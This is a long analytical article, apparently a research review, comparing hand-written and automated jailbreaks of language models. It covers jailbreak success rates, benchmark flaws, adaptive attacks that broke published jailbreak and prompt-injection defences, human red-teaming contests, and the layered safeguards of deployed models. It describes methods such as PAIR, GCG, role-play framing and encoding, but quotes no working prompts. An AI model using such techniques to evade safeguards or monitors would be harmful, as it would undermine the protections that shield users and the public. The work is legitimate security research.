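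*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used questions with known answers to measure how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 to refuse school mathematics problems and questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, then used jailbreaks to make it answer them again. With PAIR, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by up to 91%. A long prompt full of examples of compliance preserved accuracy, as did a simple change to the system prompt.

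Losses of this size can reverse a ranking. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests but reduces the model's accuracy by 90% produces fewer correct answers than one that works on 30% and doesn't reduce accuracy. The result for PAIR is hard to reconcile with its high score on StrongREJECT, which rates how convincing and specific an answer is but doesn't check whether it is right. Small errors also matter more in a mathematics problem than in a request for a persuasive letter, since one changed number makes the answer wrong.

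The loss may be smaller for the newest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. With the most time to think, Opus 4.6 lost very little under almost any of them. *The Jailbreak Tax*, however, found that the loss was no smaller for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than for the 70-billion-parameter one. The Claude study used harmless biology questions and one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks don't get past that company's current filters. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a strong model could give a good answer to an encoded request that a weak model would garble, and strict scoring would lower obfuscation's success rate by less.

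### Questions that break no policy

A test can also go wrong because some of its questions are not forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten questions about political activities in the CISPA set with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two questions that broke no rule.

Many of the ten questions ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate or a policy. Llama 3 often replied with generic advice or asked for more details. Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks did especially well on political activities, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such activities. The critics consider that conclusion misleading, because a high success rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often jailbreaks produce forbidden campaign work.

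Other test sets have similar problems. Souly and colleagues found a request for ideas about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and a question about whether the user's symptoms mean cancer, with no symptoms listed. Another set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably never learned. Unanswerable questions lower every method's score.

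Harmless questions in a test set can change which attack ranks first. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions are harmless and that the model answers all of them when asked plainly. Attack A succeeds on half of the 60 forbidden questions, but its strange wording ruins the answers to half of the harmless ones, so it scores 30 + 20 = 50. Attack B succeeds on only 40% of the forbidden questions but doesn't affect the answers to the harmless ones, so it scores 24 + 40 = 64. Attack B ranks first even though Attack A gets more forbidden questions answered. Something similar happened in the CISPA results for Llama 3.1, where LAA ranked first because of the milder categories.

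Souly and colleagues built their own set of 313 requests, all of which models from several major developers refused when asked plainly. Each request also had to have a factual answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. This makes answers easier to check, but it excludes requests for rare expertise, where a jailbreak could do the most harm.

### What a fair comparison needs

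A fair test of hand-written and optimized prompts would use requests that the target model refuses but is able to answer. It would give each method the same number of answers from the target and report the success rate at several points, such as one, ten and 100 answers. It would also repeat the plain request the same number of times, as Luo and Han did for each of their attack families. Nguyen and colleagues add that methods given the same number of answers can still use different amounts of computing, since GCG also computes gradients and PAIR also runs a second language model. The test would need to report that extra computing separately.

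Researchers should score the final results with a different judge from the one that guides the search, and compare its verdicts with human labels for every attack and target model tested. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method. This takes far less work than labelling every answer and would still expose a problem as large as the one with translation.

A low score for a search method may reflect a mistake in the test. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 and judged an answer after every step. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when their program accounted for an invisible space that the model puts at the start of each reply, and on 63% when it did not. On Llama 3.1, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups, and fell to 47% when the system message was left out. Fixed templates involve fewer such details, so a careless test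 is likely to underrate search methods more.

Most test sets are too small to separate methods with similar scores. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%. Researchers could detect smaller differences by testing both methods on the same requests, publishing the result for each request, and counting how often one method succeeds where the other fails. Repeating the whole search several times would also show how much of a difference comes from one lucky run.

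## Human attackers against automated search

Most comparisons so far have used fixed templates as the hand-written prompts. Researchers inserted each forbidden request into the template and changed nothing when the attack failed. A person attacking a chatbot also searches, by reading the refusal, guessing what caused it and writing something else. An algorithm that outperforms AIM or DAN, which are fixed texts from 2023, therefore does not necessarily outperform the people who write such prompts.

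*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes strong attacks, whether human or automated, as repeating four steps: proposing prompts, scoring the results, selecting the promising ones and updating how new prompts are proposed. Human testers use judgement and memory for the steps that a gradient method computes numerically.

In 2023, people who revised their prompts did much better than automated methods, but those methods have since improved. In a 2025 test that gave people and an automated search the same tasks, the search did about as well as the most persistent individuals, but not as well as a crowd. The tasks did not involve harmful requests.

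### Adaptive attacks as a standard

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence. Security researchers normally test a system this way, assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that most tests of jailbreak defences are weaker, because developers either replay a fixed set of old prompts or run a general method such as GCG with little computing power and no changes. Similar testing had already failed in research on image classifiers, where variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defences.

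The team attacked 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Some defend against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | Threat | Result of the automated attack | People listed as attackers? |
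|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% | No |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% | No |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% | No |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | No |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Injection into agents | Over 95% | Yes |
| MetaSecAlign | Injection into agents | 96% | Yes |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection into agents | Over 90% | Yes |
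| PIGuard | Injection into agents | 71% | Yes |
| MELON | Injection into agents | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design | Yes |

RPO adds a computed instruction to the model's prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model so that harmful answers break down. Reinforcement learning produced the 98% and 100% success rates, and a gradient method based on GCG reached 96% against RPO. The study didn't test human attackers against either defence, so its jailbreak results can't show whether people or programs do better.

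The reinforcement-learning attack starts from a language model without safety training. In each session, the model sends a prompt to the defended system, receives the answer and a score, and revises the prompt, for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions per request, for a total of 160 prompts. The researchers also update the attacking model's weights to favour the approaches that scored well. PAIR revises prompts in a similar way but does not update its attacking model's weights.

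RPO, a carefully tuned instruction, blocked the examples used to build it, but one prompt that got past it presented the request as material for a spy thriller. That prompt was both optimized and a role-play. Nasr and colleagues did not notice any new kind of attack that worked against RPO but would fail on an undefended model.

These results also cast doubt on Prompt-Guard's perfect scores against AIM, AutoDAN and LAA in the CISPA tests, which used prompts that nobody had adapted to the filter. Nasr and colleagues tested a later version of Prompt-Guard and gave their search its confidence score after each try. The search got past the filter more than 90% of the time, though with injections instead of jailbreaks.

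Adaptive attacks can exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand. They also stress that a single successful attack shows that a defence is not robust, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough.

### One search against a crowd

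More than 500 people took part in the human side of the study, an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent handles email, travel and office tasks. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

An automated search attacked 29 of the scenarios that the human contestants faced, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The search used a genetic algorithm, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing new candidate prompts based on earlier ones and their scores, and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded on 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%). The contestants collectively scored 100%, because at least one of them succeeded on each scenario.

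Pooling the human attackers' results gives them a large advantage, because each extra person works like an extra try. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of solving a scenario, at least one of them would solve it about 98% of the time. The automated search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help the search a lot, since its results vary widely from run to run.

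The search and individual contestants are more evenly matched. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best scored 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two scored less than it did. Three people are too few to represent skilled attackers in general. They also spread their effort unevenly, while the search had the same limit for each scenario. However, the search received the filters' scores, which the contestants never saw.

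The success rate per submission is less useful here because it mostly reflects who took part and how they used their attempts. Shorter prompts earned more points, so contestants kept submitting new versions after they had already won, and beginners' failures counted as much as experts' successes. With a defence in place, the rate ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%, depending on the model and task. On one model, the Spotlighting defence raised it from 28.8% to 43.7%.

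### Experts against the automated attacks of 2023

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), did use harmful requests. The researchers hired experienced testers, most of whom had attacked several leading models before release. The testers could hold conversations of any length but saw only the model's replies. Each of 240 HarmBench requests went first to one tester, who had 30 minutes. If that attempt failed, a second or third tester could start from scratch.

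The targets were four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and PAIR, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. For Cygnet, a commercial model, the team took the 0% success rate from its developers' paper instead of running the attacks.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
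|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | PAIR, 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | PAIR, 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | GCG, 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scoring did not favour the human attackers. A human reviewer had to approve each of their jailbreaks, and GPT-4o then rejected 6% to 12% of those approved. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

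The two sides still worked under very different conditions. The automated attacks were limited to a single message and ran with standard settings, whereas 91.6% of the people's successes took more than one turn. People also cost orders of magnitude more, according to Li and colleagues, who warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better. The results are stronger evidence about the defences, because a near-zero success rate for six published attacks did not mean that a model would resist a determined person for half an hour.

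The ranking of the defences also depended on whether the attacks were automated or human. Automated attacks broke Cygnet less often than RR, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often. A developer who chose between the two using only automated results would have picked the one that was easier for people to break.

RR comes from the same paper as the Circuit Breakers defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked a year later. Six standard automated attacks together broke RR on 8.3% of requests, and people broke it on 51.7%. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers on 100% of requests with adaptive reinforcement learning. The two studies used different budgets and judging procedures, so the last two figures can't be used to rank people against programs. But they suggest that people had a large lead in 2024 in good part because the automated attacks were weak.

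### How much the conversation matters

People may also have succeeded more often because they could send the model several messages, while the programs had only one. *M2S* (2025) tested whether the conversation was necessary by rewriting each of the successful conversations published by Li and colleagues as a single structured prompt. These prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time on a range of models, up to 17.5 percentage points more than the original conversations, and used less than half as many tokens on average.

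The rates are high partly because every conversation in the collection had already worked on some model. Even so, the result suggests that the conversation mainly helped the person find an approach, which then fit into one message that anyone could paste. A fixed hand-written prompt can therefore be the result of a long human search, just as a GCG suffix is the result of an automated one.

Automated attackers can also hold conversations. In *AutoAdv* (2025), one that revised its approach after each reply had a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% in one. Five turns give the attacker five chances, so part of the increase would probably also appear with five separate messages. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one single-prompt attempt and one conversation for each harmful request, and still found that conversations exposed more weaknesses. However, it used a different method to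 write the single prompts, so their quality may have differed.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) explains why such results are hard to interpret. A multi-turn attack involves deciding what to send and when to retry, change direction or stop, and researchers usually publish these choices as one package. A higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions or a larger budget. The same problem affects comparisons with people, who make these decisions without recording them.

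### Students with two hours

Li and colleagues hired professional testers, whereas *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) studied less experienced attackers. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students wrote mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

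| Type of attack | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-optimized triggers | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning (misleading context or examples) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
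| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Pre-optimized triggers had the highest success rate, 23.5%, but the students lacked the time and equipment to run searches themselves. The organizers instead let them paste in strings that earlier studies had found, such as the suffixes of Zou and colleagues. The researchers labeled a conversation as a pre-optimized trigger when it relied mainly on such a string. The 23.5% therefore measures how well old optimized prompts transfer to a new model, and a search run on Minerva itself might have done better.

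The triggers' success rate also comes from only 51 conversations, 12 of which succeeded. If the conversations were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, a range that includes the rates of three of the seven hand-written families. Some individual hand-written techniques succeeded more often than the triggers. DAN prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8%, and prefix injection worked in 31.1%. Averaging across a family hides its most successful prompts, as it did with the templates that Shen and colleagues collected.

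Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the conversations by hand and gave each one every family label that applied, so the successes of the seven families add up to 311, although only 185 conversations succeeded. A successful conversation that combined a fictional character with rules against refusing counted for both families, and the table can't show which of the two made it succeed.

The success rates are far lower than those in most jailbreak studies, mainly because the team counted each branch of a conversation as a separate case, including every abandoned idea. Students averaged about 28 branches and four successes each, with about three student messages per branch. Li and colleagues, by contrast, counted a request as a success if any of up to three people broke it in 30 minutes of trying.

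The tasks also differed from the usual ones. Some students tried to obtain dangerous information, but others tried to make the model show bias, state falsehoods or reveal a hidden word. One task, breaking an arbitrary rule, had a 48% success rate, which raised the average for any technique that students often used on it.

Ordinary users seem to resemble the students more than the professionals. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak attempts with everyday conversations and found that the jailbreaks were not significantly more complex. Newer models gave fewer toxic answers, while users' attempts stayed about the same. The paper suggests that most users don't get past a certain level of sophistication. But complexity is not a reliable measure of effectiveness, since a short, well-aimed prompt can work where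 an elaborate one fails.

### Attacks by hand and by script

Many attackers combine their own ideas with a program. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a training site run by the security company Dreadnode. Its 30 challenges mostly ask users to extract a secret that a model is instructed to protect, so they test related skills but don't involve the usual harmful requests.

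Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used a script for at least part of the work. Within the second group, the success rate was 76.9% for purely automated efforts and 63.1% for those that mixed scripts with manual sessions. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on several of these only a few people had tried it.

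Much of the difference may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and only about 2% of all attempts succeeded. The number of attempts also helped determine how the researchers classified sessions. They initially labeled sessions with ten or fewer attempts "manual" and those with more than 1,000 "automated", so a user who gave up after five messages counted as a failure of the manual approach. People who can write a script may also be better attackers to begin with.

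Successful manual attacks were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes per solved challenge against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this comparison is biased too, because people don't write scripts for challenges they can solve by hand in a minute. In one example, a user got the secret by hand on the 12th try by disguising the request as a game. In another, a script failed 613 times before a small variation worked, and few people would have kept trying that long. The team recommends that people look for a promising idea and then use programs to explore variations of it, but mixed efforts had a lower success rate, so the results don't directly support this advice.

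### What people still contribute

People are still better at finding new kinds of attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists several strategies that people discovered and automated methods do not find on their own, although these strategies transfer well between models once known. Attacks such as PAIR take such ideas from the examples in their instructions. The search in Nasr and colleagues' study tried many encodings, formats and disguises, but the team saw no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

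A program may not need a new strategy, however. The spy-thriller prompt used a very old one and still got past RPO. If a model has weaknesses of known kinds, a program may find them by trying hundreds of variations. Human inventiveness matters most when developers have blocked the known approaches.

Some programs now depend less on human ideas. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an AI agent that proposes its own attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B, the agent's attacks alone succeeded 78% of the time, and a library of human-designed attacks alone succeeded 75% of the time. The paper reports both 82% and 86% for the two combined. No people took part as attackers. The agent chose among the attacks in both cases, so the test compares only the two collections of ideas. *SEMA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a multi-turn attacker without giving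 it any existing strategies.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

When models replace human attackers, more capable models tend to succeed more often. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries each, using PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores in the social sciences predicted success better than those in science and engineering, which fits the idea that these attacks work by persuasion.

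Targets also became harder to break as they became more capable. What counted was the gap between the two, which the researchers defined as

*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*),

where *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as shares of 1, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For the typical target they found

logit(ASR) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

When the attacker and target are equally capable, *δ* is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. To forecast human attackers' success, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a person with an exam score of 0.898. The formula predicts that this person would succeed 64% of the time against a target that scores 0.80 and 11% of the time against one that scores 0.95. On this view, any attacker of fixed ability will eventually succeed less often as targets improve, while new attacking models will keep up with new targets.

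No people took part in the experiment, so the forecast depends on how well an exam score represents a person's skill at jailbreaking. Exam scores were a poor guide to the targets' defences in at least four cases, as the earliest Llama models in the study resisted far more than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues also note that people learn throughout their lives and carry tricks from one request to the next, while the four attacks start afresh each time. They cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the best attacking models performed about as well as experienced human testers. Only the models' scores were rising quickly at that time. But people can also become better attackers if they can supply ideas that the strongest available model lacks and have it do the writing.

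## What happens on deployed systems

In most published tests, researchers send a prompt to a model and score the reply. A commercial chatbot is a larger system, in which other programs read the conversation and can block it. The company can also ban accounts and change its defences at any time. These measures all make jailbreaks harder, but some mainly stop fixed templates and others mainly slow down searches. Companies and public bodies have tested such systems at length, usually to measure how hard they are to break. Their results rarely separate hand-written prompts from automated ones.

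### The layers around a model

OpenAI trains refusals into the model, adds a second layer of classifiers outside it, and looks for abuse after the fact. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. In a 2025 report on its own safeguards, Anthropic listed similar layers, along with access controls, a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and bounties for reporting them.

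Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms that differ only in these outer layers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology. Testers who overlook this switch could conclude that a jailbreak worked on Fable when Opus 4.8 wrote the answer.

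Strict classifiers also catch harmless requests. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. If, for example, they triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 was an attack, at least 97.5% of the triggers would fall on harmless sessions. These false alarms limit how strict a company can make its classifiers.

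### What each layer does to templates and searches

| Safeguard | Effect on fixed templates | Effect on searches |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Strong once the classifier has learned the template | Weaker if the search produces varied wording |
| Output classifier | Can catch a harmful answer whatever the prompt looked like | The same |
| Account bans | Small if the template works at once | Large, because failures draw attention |
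| Rate limits | Small | Large for methods that need many queries |
| Hidden model internals | None | Rule out gradient methods on the product itself |
| Patching | Can stop a known template for every user | Can stop a finished prompt, but the attacker can search again |

A simple model shows why bans matter more to a search. If each query succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

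*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *b* = 0.05, a template that works on half of queries succeeds before a ban 95% of the time. A method that works on 1% of queries succeeds before a ban only 17% of the time, so its user would need about six accounts on average. Without bans, both would eventually succeed.

The formula treats every query alike, whereas a good search improves its prompts as it goes. But the target can change too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make its refusals stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker whose failures lead to a flag would then face a harder target. OpenAI also says it improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from several conversations. That could hamper methods like PAIR, which assume the target has no memory of earlier prompts.

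Attackers can avoid bans and rate limits by optimizing a prompt on an open model and sending only the finished version to the product, but that prompt then has to work on a model it wasn't optimized for.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. This is another case of mismatched generalization, here between two models, and both hand-written and automated disguises can exploit it.

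### Tests of Anthropic's Fable models

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack it through a bug bounty. ITPro quotes the company as saying that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no *universal jailbreak*, meaning an attack that works across a range of malicious requests on one model. Outside testing organizations also failed to find one. It is unclear from the statement how much of the work people did by hand.

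Attacks can still succeed on individual requests despite this result. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, TAP got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5.02% of requests. Those requests covered ten categories of harm, while Fable's extra classifiers concentrate on cybersecurity and biology, so the model's own refusals may have been the only defense against many of them. TAP also wrote a new prompt for each request, which is easier than finding one attack that works on many.

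People also disagree about what counts as a success on a deployed model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, which Anthropic said was not a real one. Another reported technique prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases.

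That figure describes one known technique. When OpenAI appeared to block old templates in November 2023, adding small typing errors made some of them work again, so a patch also needs testing against variations. Even the unchanged technique might succeed after many attempts, if the attacker could keep an account that long.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, describes the attackers in more detail. All four tests in the table concern cybersecurity safeguards.

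| Attacker | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model per task | A program confirmed that the attack had reached its goal | Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | A working exploit for a publicly known flaw | None from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 manual and automated prompts | Output that an attacker could use as a weapon | None |
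| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information | Success on 2 dual-use queries |

Anthropic's own attacker is a language model without safety training that plays the part of a human tester. It is told when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Its tasks include building ransomware inside an isolated test environment, and success requires working software, a much stricter standard than a judge's opinion that an answer looks harmful. The attacker gets up to 400 calls, which is more than in the original PAIR experiments but half as many as the automated search had in the contest against human prompt injectors.

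Trajectory Labs initially reported 11 breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one consisted of work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had sent only requests that the policy allows. Six of these produced no working exploit, and in the other four, a weaker second model had supplied the critical steps of the exploit. A judge that looked for relevant technical content might have counted all ten as successes, while Anthropic counted none against Fable 5.1. Anthropic has an interest in a low count. It expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results unaided, but it reports no test of this.

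The results from Gray Swan are somewhat uncertain because the sample is small. Zero successes on 100 harmful queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3% on similar queries. In a separate set of 24 code-review scenarios, Shade got the model to identify flaws, which Anthropic allows, but never to produce a working exploit.

These tests can't show whether hand-written or automated attacks work better. 10a Labs pooled its manual and automated prompts, and the other teams worked on different tasks with different definitions of success. Trajectory Labs' testers relied on extensive manual revision for the approaches that came closest, but no program attempted the same tasks under the same limits. The automated attackers also use techniques developed by people. For example, Gray Swan trained Shade partly on attack techniques from its public contests.

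The system card also reports that, without the extra safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The instructions Anthropic adds on its website improved how the model handled these requests. Someone testing the bare model through the API may therefore find weaknesses that website visitors would not encounter, and the reverse can happen when a filter fails.

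Anthropic has since loosened the filters. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two areas account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because it was measured in ordinary use, where attacks are presumably rare.

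### Results for other companies' models

In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At most 8.5% of requests to Astra therefore got a useful harmful answer, compared with at most 41% for Sol.

The choice of prompts may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. If the set includes prompts that testers kept because they had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, that model is bound to do worse on them than Astra, which played no part in their selection. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same amount of time with each model. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra, but the refusal figures do not show how many of the prompts came from those attacks rather than from people.

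OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers. This comparison doesn't show whether prompts written by people or by programs are more effective. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives even less information about jailbreaks. Its safety results are percentage changes from an earlier model, and they come from automated evaluations, which the card distinguishes from human evaluation and red teaming.

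An outside company, 0DIN, has tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It reports that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The 30% drop between the two Opus models suggests that some existing prompts stop working with each release. The drop to 11 is harder to interpret because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing, and it expects the count to rise. These tests measure how quickly known jailbreaks stop working, whether hand-written or optimized, but not how long an attacker would need to find a replacement.

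### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, work with leading companies to test their safeguards by posing as attackers. By the time of the institute's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the attacks apparently caused little of the "jailbreak tax", the drop in answer quality seen in some laboratory tests.

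The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks made the model comply with a similarly high share of requests it had been trained to refuse, so success rates alone would have made the two systems look equally weak.

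The comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields, and the time taken can depend on the expert. It also compares a known attack with a new one, rather than a hand-written attack with an automated one. The institute does not separate its results by how the experts produced their prompts, so it can't rank the two methods.

Defences elsewhere had improved less. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on topics other than biological misuse. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, because users can switch off the external classifiers and the developer can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. An old template may therefore still be the easiest way to attack a poorly defended product.

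More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using attacks from a public contest on AI agents, the institute compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found a clearer link between a target's exam score and its resistance, but they tested each target against a range of attackers, while the institute used a curated set of attacks. The institute attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

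Studies can account for effort the same way they account for the number of tries, by reporting the share of requests for which an attacker has succeeded after ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week, instead of a single success rate. With a one-hour limit, an attack like the institute's first would score close to 100% and one like its second would score zero, but with an eight-hour limit they would tie.

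A universal jailbreak also costs less per request the more often the attacker uses it. If finding it takes a set-up time *S* and each use takes a time *r*, the average time for *n* requests is

*S*/*n* + *r*.

Suppose a universal prompt takes seven hours to find and ten seconds to use, while an automated search needs no set-up but takes five minutes per request. The universal prompt takes less total time only if it is used for at least 87 requests. If the company patches the prompt after 50, the search would have been the better choice. Rapid patching takes away much of the advantage of a reusable prompt, even when it can't prevent the first success.

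The hours, queries and money an attack requires are different obstacles. In tests by Xu and colleagues, PAIR used about 74,000 tokens per request on a small open model. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost between $0.59 and $2.96. An experienced tester's time costs far more. For an automated attacker, the price of tokens is probably a smaller obstacle than the risk of losing accounts.

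Hours from different tests can't be compared directly either. SC Media reports that the UK institute tested the launch version of Fable 5 and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, its testers could also get the model to take several harmful steps with software tools, though they never completed a long attack. Yet the bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The two groups may have differed in skill and access, and they may have defined success differently. The institute warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the testing window was short and the staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

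The effort a jailbreak took the first attacker may also be a poor guide to the effort it takes the next. Once a prompt is online, anyone else can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it, even if it took an expert a week to write or a program a week to compute. Anthropic and partner organizations have drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1, the scale is based on how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone else could obtain it.
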